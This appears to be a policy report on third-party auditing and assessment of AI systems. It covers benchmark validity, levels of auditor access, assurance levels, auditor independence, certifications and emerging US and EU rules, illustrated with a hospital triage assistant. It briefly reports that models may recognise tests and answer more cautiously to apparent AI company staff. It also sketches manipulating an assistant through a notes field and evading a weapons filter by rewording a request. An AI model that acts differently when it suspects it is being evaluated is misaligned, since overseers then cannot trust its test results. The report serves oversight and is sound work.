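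Ren and colleagues count MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test how well a model's answers match human preferences, as tests of alignment. Scores on MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability, and scores on Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.62. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench was in effect another test of general ability. Its scores correlated just as strongly with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its score by training a bigger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

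The result is less surprising for these two tests than it would be for a test of dishonesty, because people prefer competent answers. A test that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, since an assistant that knows more medicine may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But its score can't separate safety from ability, which is a problem when a developer claims credit for its safety work, or when a more capable model could do more harm in the wrong hands. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is valid, because random scores wouldn't correlate with ability either. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so an assessor would have to recalculate the figures for current ones.

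Bean and colleagues then looked at how carefully researchers build such tests in general. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model screened out most of these, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each. Almost all had a weakness somewhere:

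- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data were easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way.
- 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed.
- 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

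The last figure matters because small differences between scores are often due to chance. With 500 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so another model that scores 91% may be no better.

Reusing convenient questions can also make results misleading. Some benchmarks reuse an exam that students sit without calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score there wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. Benchmarks also often measure a second skill by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a fixed format. If the hospital's test accepts only "2" and the model writes "level two", the test would record a dangerous error that the model didn't make. Bean and colleagues advise testing such skills separately.

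These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only published academic benchmarks. The private tests that developers run before a release could be better or worse.

A measure of any of these attributes can be invalid, for example if it assesses resilience by speed alone. Validity can also depend on who appears to be asking. Models may recognise tests, and research by the non-profit lab Transluce found that they gave slightly more cautious answers to people who appeared to be AI company staff.

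### What each kind of access makes checkable

A valid test is useless if the assessor can't run it. The table uses the hospital's assistant as an example to show how more access lets an assessor check more claims.

| The assessor can see | Claims that become checkable | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the finished product | How often it makes serious errors on the assessor's own cases | What it would do if its safeguards failed |
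| Outputs of several versions, with safeguards switched off | The worst the model can do, and how much the safeguards help | What inside the model causes a failure |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether explanations depend on what the model learned, and what further training brings out | Which data and choices produced the model |
| Training records and internal documents | Whether test questions were in the training data, and whether the developer published only its best results | Whether people follow the documents |
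| Staff, in private interviews | Who really decides, and which objections nobody wrote down | Anything that staff conceal together |

The rows need not come in this order. To check accountability, an assessor would learn more from talking to the night nurses for an hour than from a copy of the weights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers people the most important source. He argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). An employee can tell the assessor which of those documents matter.

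Giving auditors deeper access raises the risk of leaks, but other industries have dealt with similar problems. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study the target's secrets on isolated computers, and its members stay out of business decisions that could benefit from what they learn. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. For example, auditors could work at the developer's offices or on devices the developer monitors, and sensitive material could be divided among them so that nobody sees all of it. Contracts can also make auditors liable for leaks.

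A secure test environment should hide the assessor's test questions from the developer as well as the model's weights from the assessor. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this on sealed areas of Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The assessor can also plant distinctive text among the questions and later check whether a new model has learned it. For a few narrow claims, such as a test score, cryptographic proofs can replace access.

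Developers sometimes refuse to give auditors the access they request. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors likewise count an unjustified refusal against the company. Otherwise, a developer could improve its report by withholding the most unfavorable evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

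Readers of an audit can't easily tell how deeply the auditor looked, so accountants state whether a conclusion carries "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most capable systems and the companies that build them. They call their cost figures very uncertain, and their dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible |
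|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

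At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system from the outside. They can query several versions of it, switch off the filters that block harmful requests, read a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key people. This access can reveal dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, or an obvious gap between the company's policy and its paperwork. The auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, including its account of how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues count the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

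At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They see part of the model's internals, samples of the training logs and records of past decisions, and interview staff in several departments. They also repeat some of the company's own tests to check the published results, and confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. Such an audit should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still has to assume that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones and that the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments could come close to this level if it extends to the company's decisions.

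At AAL-3, the auditors can examine anything in the company, including the weights and the training data. They can question anyone relevant and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, which would reveal a large model trained in secret. Someone other than the company pays them. The audit still relies on the assumptions that the monitoring works, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

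At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a company or even a state with great resources is trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced visits, take chips apart to look for tampering, and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The auditors still have to trust well-studied cryptography and assume that nobody has secretly invented a new way to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

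An audit's level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, while an AAL-1 audit of a much safer company might conclude only that three weeks of testing found no serious problem. If a developer advertised "AAL-3 audited" without the conclusion, customers would learn how thorough the audit was but would not know its findings.

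### Why findings expire

A correct finding can become misleading when the developer retrains the model, relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week of a change that would alter the result. After 26 weeks, the chance that no such change has happened is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to state the conditions on which it depends, and to lapse when one of them fails. For the hospital, the finding on serious errors might lapse when any of these happens:

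- the developer changes the model or the hospital changes a threshold
- the share of patients over 70 rises by more than ten percentage points
- the assistant makes a serious error that the assessor's tests should have caught
- twelve months pass

How often assessors should repeat a check depends on how quickly the thing they are checking changes. A company's safety culture and lines of authority change slowly, so a review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Software has to monitor the model's everyday behaviour and settings continuously, because they can change overnight.

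It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should cancel an assessor's finding. If every small update does, the hospital will rarely have a valid finding. If only a new version number does, the developer could make large changes and keep the old number. Accountants have working thresholds for when an error in a company's books is big enough to matter, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Until there is one, the assessor and the client should write down which changes will cancel the finding. They should do this before the assessment, when neither knows whom the conditions will favour.

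### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties organisation, made this argument to NTIA, a US government agency, and warned that AI companies may choose superficial auditors over rigorous ones.

Financial auditors' dependence on a few large clients has been a problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings. A common benchmark in other fields is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all clients pay equally, staying under 15% takes at least seven of them, which is hard for a firm that audits only frontier developers. Such a firm could take on other work, or the profession could accept a higher limit.

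Fees that don't depend on the findings are a safeguard, but assessors can still hope for future work from the developer. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (an association of organisations that assess AI), requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's check on employment misses people who recently worked for the developer, once consulted for it or have a job offer from it. He adds that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The employment gap can be fixed, for instance with the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people who move between developers and auditors. The leverage is harder to remove, because a developer that grants access voluntarily can always withdraw it.

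Changing who funds assessors is easier than guaranteeing them access. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund assessors. They could then criticise a developer without losing income, but would still need a law or a binding contract to secure access.

Whoever sets the scope can determine the result without influencing the assessor. An assessor who may test a hospital's AI system only on adult patients won't find its errors on children. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow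 to change much. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the law and could find only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The law required employers to publish the results but didn't require them to stop using a biased tool.

CDT sees similar risks in current proposals. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT noted in a September paper that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. It also warned of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors. A $300,000 audit is a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Miranda Bogen, who heads CDT's AI Governance Lab, adds that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up. In the hospital, the contract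 could provide such a tool by letting the director switch the assistant off if it fails.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, expects politics and business to decide what gets redacted. Some redaction is unavoidable, but the developer shouldn't make the final decision. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes, and the company's board and a regulator could receive the unredacted text.

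More than 100 researchers and practitioners, among them Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, Bogen, signed a letter with conditions that cover much of this ground. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to:

- use evaluators whom they don't own, govern, do other significant business with or pay according to the findings
- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
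- let evaluators speak directly to the board and publish their methods and findings, after a time-limited redaction for a few stated reasons
- protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding over unflattering results
- give evaluators the access of their own highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data

Meeting these conditions would make an assessment much more credible than one under a confidential contract. But evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may still come to like them, and Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Using several organisations helps, because they are less likely to all become lenient. Rotating evaluators regularly would also help, but it would remove the people who know the company best.

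### Whether outside assessors can keep up

The main practical objection to outside assessment is that too few outsiders have the skills to do it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Anthropic told NTIA that private AI labs employ the people who are good at red teaming. The systems also change faster than assessors can write reports on them.

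Demand may well create a supply of qualified assessors, but training them takes years. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators in frontier labs. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would turn independent verification into a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, much as financial auditing became an expected part of business. Research that NTIA cites supports training, common standards and accreditation for AI auditors, based on experience in other sectors. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI, so they stand to gain from more auditing, although stricter supervision would apply to them too.

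A better reply for the near term is that checking work usually takes fewer people than doing it. An assessor who repeats a sample of the developer's tests doesn't need a team as large as the one that built the model. British and American government institutes have already found safety problems in models before release that the developers had missed, and the developers fixed them. Even the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add expertise in some contexts. A lead auditor that lacks a skill, such as knowledge of biological weapons, can hire a specialist and remain responsible for the whole assessment.

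GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work inside a company continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. They would then see a risky change when it happened instead of months later. But a quarterly report can describe a system that no longer exists, so evaluators also need a way to raise urgent problems immediately.

The shortage of experts makes independence harder. Many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them or used to work there. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, but including them without limits would undermine the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a lead auditor may not own shares in the audited company, but a former employee may help with one narrow technical task if they disclose any stake. The compromise is reasonable for a task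 whose result someone else can repeat, such as rerunning a test, but riskier for a judgement that nobody can easily check, such as whether a company's leaders take safety seriously.

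## Whether one general audit can cover every attribute

The hospital's medical director has six claims to check and would probably prefer one audit that covers them all. A general audit follows the same procedure for every company and ends in one conclusion. Companies can already buy certificates that come close to this, and American politicians have begun to call for outside audits of the largest AI developers but have not settled what the auditors should examine.

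### The argument against a general audit

The case against a general audit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The six attributes belong to different things: the model, the system and the organisation.
2. Evidence for one attribute is weak evidence for another.
3. A fixed procedure yields mainly one kind of evidence, usually documents and interviews.
4. One pass through such a procedure therefore can't support all six claims.

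The attributes largely belong to different things, so the report needs several conclusions. That alone doesn't mean the hospital needs several audits, because an assessor can examine a model and interview a complaints officer in the same week.

A finding about one attribute is strong evidence for a claim about another only if the finding is much more common when that claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the director thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant meets its safety claim, which is odds of 7 to 3. The assessor finds that the developer keeps excellent records. If 90% of products that meet such a claim have excellent records, and so do 75% of those that don't, the finding multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, and the chance rises to only 74%. A clean test on 600 urgent adults is much stronger evidence. If 90% of safe products would pass it but only 5% of unsafe ones would,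 a pass multiplies the odds by 18, and the chance rises to about 98%. These percentages are invented, but many unsafe products probably do have good records, because keeping records takes less skill than preventing rare errors.

A bad finding about one attribute is usually stronger evidence about the others than a good finding is. If the assessor discovers that the developer falsified its log of software changes, the director should also doubt the published error rates and anything else that depends on the developer's word.

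The premise about fixed procedures is easier to dispute, because an audit can include technical tests. But a single procedure for banks, hospitals and chatbot companies can't specify a test on 600 urgent adults. It can have an auditor read files and talk to staff to check whether the company has set a limit on errors and tested against it. A fixed procedure is especially unsuitable for security, because a test that never changes soon measures only how well the developer prepared for it.

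In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail unless we start to think*, the engineering firm Synoptix similarly objects that a standard set of controls assumes the risks can be listed in advance, whatever the model, data or use. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI or how they might arise, so any such list made now would be partly guesswork.

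The argument therefore rules out one fixed procedure with one verdict, but not a single audit in which assessors use a different method for each claim.

### What existing certificates attest

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it justifies doing so. An outside certifying body reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

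The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. Suppose the hospital's developer decides that putting 1 in 50 urgent adults in level 4 or 5 is acceptable, writes down its reasons, and reviews the decision every year. The auditor could find that the process meets the standard, although the error rate is four times the hospital's limit. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for considering such risks, but it falls far short of showing that the assistant is safe.

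A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls over a company's information systems. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, publishes the criteria for these reports. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the criteria as a framework for licensed, independent accountants. The AICPA is revising them and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. To test this, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check when the company closed their accounts.

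Neither of these requires anyone to attack a model or measure its errors. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, announced a joint offering that partly fills this gap by combining a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, which includes technical tests of agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The table shows roughly what each part covers.

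| Attribute | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A process for assessing harm | Not covered | Tests for harmful outputs |
| Security | A process for managing the risk | Controls over the company's systems, but not attacks on a model's behaviour | Attacks on the agent |
| Resilience | A process for managing the risk | Backups and recovery, if the company adds availability | Plans for failures, and tests for false answers and faulty use of tools |
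| Interpretability | No test of explanations | Not covered | No test of whether explanations are faithful |
| Transparency | Information for users and others | A description of the system, which the accountant checks and customers can request | Disclosure policies |
| Accountability | Named roles inside the company | Who may approve changes to systems | Named roles and records of the agent's actions |

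The joint offering therefore covers security most fully and safety only in part. It barely addresses interpretability, and although it covers roles and records, it doesn't establish that a patient could hold anyone accountable for a mistake. Its breadth comes from adding a second method to the accountants' usual one, which supports the premise that a single procedure yields mainly one kind of evidence.

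AIUC-1's technical tests take place every quarter. Assuming, as before, a 5% chance of a relevant change each week, a result has a 51% chance of still holding after 13 weeks and a 7% chance after a year. Quarterly tests are therefore a large improvement on annual ones, but about half of results would be out of date by the end of the quarter.

Customers also need to know which product a certificate covers. The accounting-software company BlackLine describes its platform as the first of its kind to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A customer who connects a BlackLine agent to a new payment system creates a combination that the testers may never have seen.

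### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144 of 2021. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

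If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the law doesn't set a pass mark.

In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

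The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

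Most of this record reflects the law's narrow scope and weak enforcement rather than a flaw in the audit method. To show that the method fails, a researcher would need cases in which a tool passed a sound audit but discriminated in a way the audit should have caught, and 18 reports provide few cases to search. One known limit of the method is that the required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected nearly every applicant over 50 could still produce good ratios.

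The law requires a narrow audit of one attribute, fairness, so the record also isn't an argument against general audits in particular. A general audit would have the same problem if companies could decide for themselves whether they needed one and nobody checked.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord sets out four layers of control for each company to adopt, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. It contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at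 a meeting with the government on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure that models don't hack other systems | A plan by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
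| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the work must be finished |
| Board committee | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure that somebody fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether outsiders will see the reports |

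Under the accord, the outside assessor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is verification, and it does not establish whether the controls are good enough for their purpose. Suppose a company's chemical weapons filter is designed to block only requests that name a known nerve agent. If it blocks all of those, the assessor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though a user could get the same instructions by describing the substance instead.

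The White House's December statement instead refers to an external auditor who will "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor who monitored models would become part of the controls, so someone else would have to assess whether the monitoring worked.

The dates create a similar problem, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor could point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but a firm that helps to write them would then struggle to judge them impartially. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this conflict and notes that the accord doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's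 company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the accord does leave those questions open.

Of the six attributes, the accord mainly concerns safety and part of accountability. The board committee can question the company's staff and judge their answers, but it belongs to the company. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish a finding, and none includes resilience or interpretability. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord's text allows for later laws.

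### State laws on outside audits

Three American states passed laws on outside audits of AI in 2026. They are at different stages, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped with some of the bills.

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, on keeping the results and on publishing them |
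| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Asks a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation |

Only Illinois requires developers to have an audit. Its law also makes them publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, so it covers more than the accord. But each developer writes its own framework, and if auditors check only whether the developer follows it, a company that promises less will find it easier to pass.

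California's register could prevent unqualified firms from selling audits, but a register with a single category would not distinguish auditors who review company policies from those who break into computers. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors with endorsements for particular specialities, which would show clients what each auditor is competent to do. Virginia's legislators could adopt the same idea if they consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

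### What a general audit does better

A general audit can save money. Suppose each of six assessors needs five days to agree terms, obtain access and learn how the hospital's assistant works, and ten days for the checks themselves. Six separate assessments would take 90 days of work. If one team did the groundwork once for all six, the total would fall to 65 days, or 70 with five days to coordinate the specialists. A general audit based on documents might take only 15 days, but most of the extra saving would come from leaving out the tests.

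The saving from a single general audit matters most for small companies. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. A start-up with four employees may be able to afford one modest certificate. A buyer who knows what that certificate covers would learn more from it than from no assessment.

A standard procedure also makes companies easier to compare on whatever it covers. If ten suppliers each commission their own tests, the hospital will receive ten reports based on different patients and different definitions of a serious error. Ten ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would let it compare how the suppliers manage AI, but not how often their products miss heart attacks. For that, it would need results from all ten products on the same test cases. Comparing products therefore requires a common test for each claim, but doesn't require a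 common procedure for all six attributes.

The best argument for a general audit is that some dangers come from how the parts of a system interact. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about the whole from examining one component. They say risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. An audit limited to released products would miss that harm.

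Suppose the developer of the hospital's assistant adds a filter that deletes suspicious wording from the nurse's notes before the model reads them. Security testers try to manipulate the assistant through the notes field and fail. Safety assessors test the model without the filter on 600 past cases, and it makes no serious errors. Both results are correct, but the filter also deletes an unusual description of chest pain, and the patient ends up in level 5. The six attributes form 15 pairs, and if each assessor examines only one attribute, nobody is responsible for checking how any two of them interact.

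A general audit catches such problems only if an auditor looks for them. Synoptix argues that many standard frameworks follow the divisions between a company's teams, so risks that cross those divisions go unnoticed, such as a security breach that introduces bias into a system. A single auditor who checks the security controls and the safety controls separately could miss the hospital's filter just as easily as two separate firms would.

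### One engagement with separate conclusions

The hospital could combine these advantages by hiring one lead assessor who brings in specialists. The lead assessor would agree the terms, obtain access, settle which version to test and write down the six claims. The specialists would check each claim by its own method, so one might test the assistant on urgent adult cases while another attacked the notes field. Each claim would get its own conclusion, stated level of assurance and conditions for expiry. Finally, the specialists would meet to look for problems that span their specialties, and retest the complete system wherever they suspected one.

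This is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers. They want a standardised process and report, but would let auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope when a problem emerges. Individual audits could also focus on particular areas, as long as audits together cover everything important. Their plan is organised around four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor could follow it thoroughly without testing whether a nurse can understand the assistant's reasons, so a client who cares about that has to add it as a separate claim.

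Some developers already use more than one assessor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A single auditor would satisfy the accord, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum wants every frontier company to use several. Several assessors will catch the dangers that arise between components only if they can see one another's findings and have time to discuss them.

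Separate conclusions also make it harder for a company to hide one bad result among five good ones. Desai warns that customers can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of a system. If the assistant met its claims on five attributes but failed on security, the developer could still truthfully advertise that it had "completed an independent audit of all six attributes". The contract should therefore require the developer to show all six conclusions wherever it mentions the audit.

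In a shared engagement, one early mistake can spoil all the results. If the developer gives the lead assessor the wrong version of the software, all six conclusions will be about a product the hospital doesn't use. If the six assessors worked independently, one of them might notice the error. Each specialist should therefore check that the software's fingerprint matches that of the hospital's copy before starting work, which takes a few minutes.

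## How to choose methods for each attribute

Before the specialists start, the lead assessor has to decide which methods they should use for each claim. To check whether the assistant recovers from a lost connection, for example, an assessor could read the hospital's recovery plan, study the logs of past outages, or pull out the cable and watch what happens. Pulling out the cable costs the most, but it is the only one of the three methods that would reliably expose a plan that doesn't work. Several public bodies have published schemes that help with this choice, though none covers all of it.

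### The UK range of methods

In 2021 CDEI ordered methods by how precisely people can measure the subject. Impact assessment is at the least precise end. People who know the setting work out in advance whom a system might affect and how, which suits harms that are uncertain, disputed or not yet observable. Canada's version at the time was a mandatory questionnaire for government departments, with 48 questions about risk and 33 about reducing it. Bias audits, compliance audits, certification and performance tests are in the middle, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, is at the most precise end.

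The hospital could use an impact assessment to examine whether frightened patients will lose trust in a department where software ranks them. A proof would suit the fixed rule that puts every patient with an oxygen level below 90% at the top of the list, because the rule is short and its requirement is exact.

CDEI says that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. That is true as long as people disagree about what fairness means. If they agree on a narrow definition, for instance that changing a patient's recorded sex must never change the urgency level, it may be possible to prove that a simple model meets it. The proof would not show whether the definition was a good one.

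CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) distinguishes compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended investigation of how the system works and what harm it could do. Risk assurance, such as an impact assessment, is a slow way to check a routine requirement, while a compliance audit is unlikely to find a danger that the standard doesn't cover.

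CDEI considers independent assessors essential for compliance assurance but not strictly necessary for risk assurance, where they mainly contribute expertise. This makes sense for a company that wants to learn about its own risks. But if the hospital has to rely on the result, it needs an independent assessor for risk assurance too, because otherwise the developer would set the scope of the assessment.

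The choice also depends on timing. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), matches methods to stages in a system's life. While a company is deciding what to build, it can assess likely impacts and check its plans against the law. Formal verification and performance testing become options at the design stage, and bias audits during development. An impact evaluation, which looks back at the effects a system has had, is possible only once people are using the system.

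The main weakness of the UK range is that two equally measurable claims can need different methods. For example, an assessor needs a performance test to count serious errors among urgent adult patients, but needs red teaming to measure whether a phrase in the notes moves a patient by two levels.

### NIST's guidance for each attribute

NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies its AI framework, gives separate guidance for each group of attributes. For safety, it recommends stress tests, deliberately introduced faults, and measurements of response time and downtime. For security and resilience, it recommends red teaming and measures such as the time an attacker needs to get past a defence. For transparency and accountability, its suggestions include tracking how often people override the system, how many complaints arrive and how long it takes to answer them. It also recommends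 testing explanations for fidelity and consistency, and having their intended users try them out.

This is closer to what the hospital needs, but it puts security and resilience under one heading, and transparency and accountability under another. A company could therefore have plenty to report under transparency and accountability by publishing a full account of its tests, even if it kept no record of who may stop a release. NIST also lists the options without ranking them by cost or strength of evidence, so a developer can pick the easiest.

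NIST's most useful advice is that an organisation should record the risks and attributes it will not or cannot measure, with its reasons, and the metrics it considered but did not use. If the developer skipped interpretability tests because they were too expensive, the hospital could read that in the file and decide whether to pay for them. NIST plans to update the playbook once it has revised the framework.

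### European standards for the AI Act

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for separate standards covering areas that include risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once these become harmonised standards, a company that follows one can normally presume that it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act.

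The requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, which include ranking emergency patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and gave companies more time to comply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that duties such as risk management and human oversight have not changed but now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

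Most of the standards are unfinished.

| Subject | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, applicable as a harmonised standard since 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, out for comment in May 2026 |
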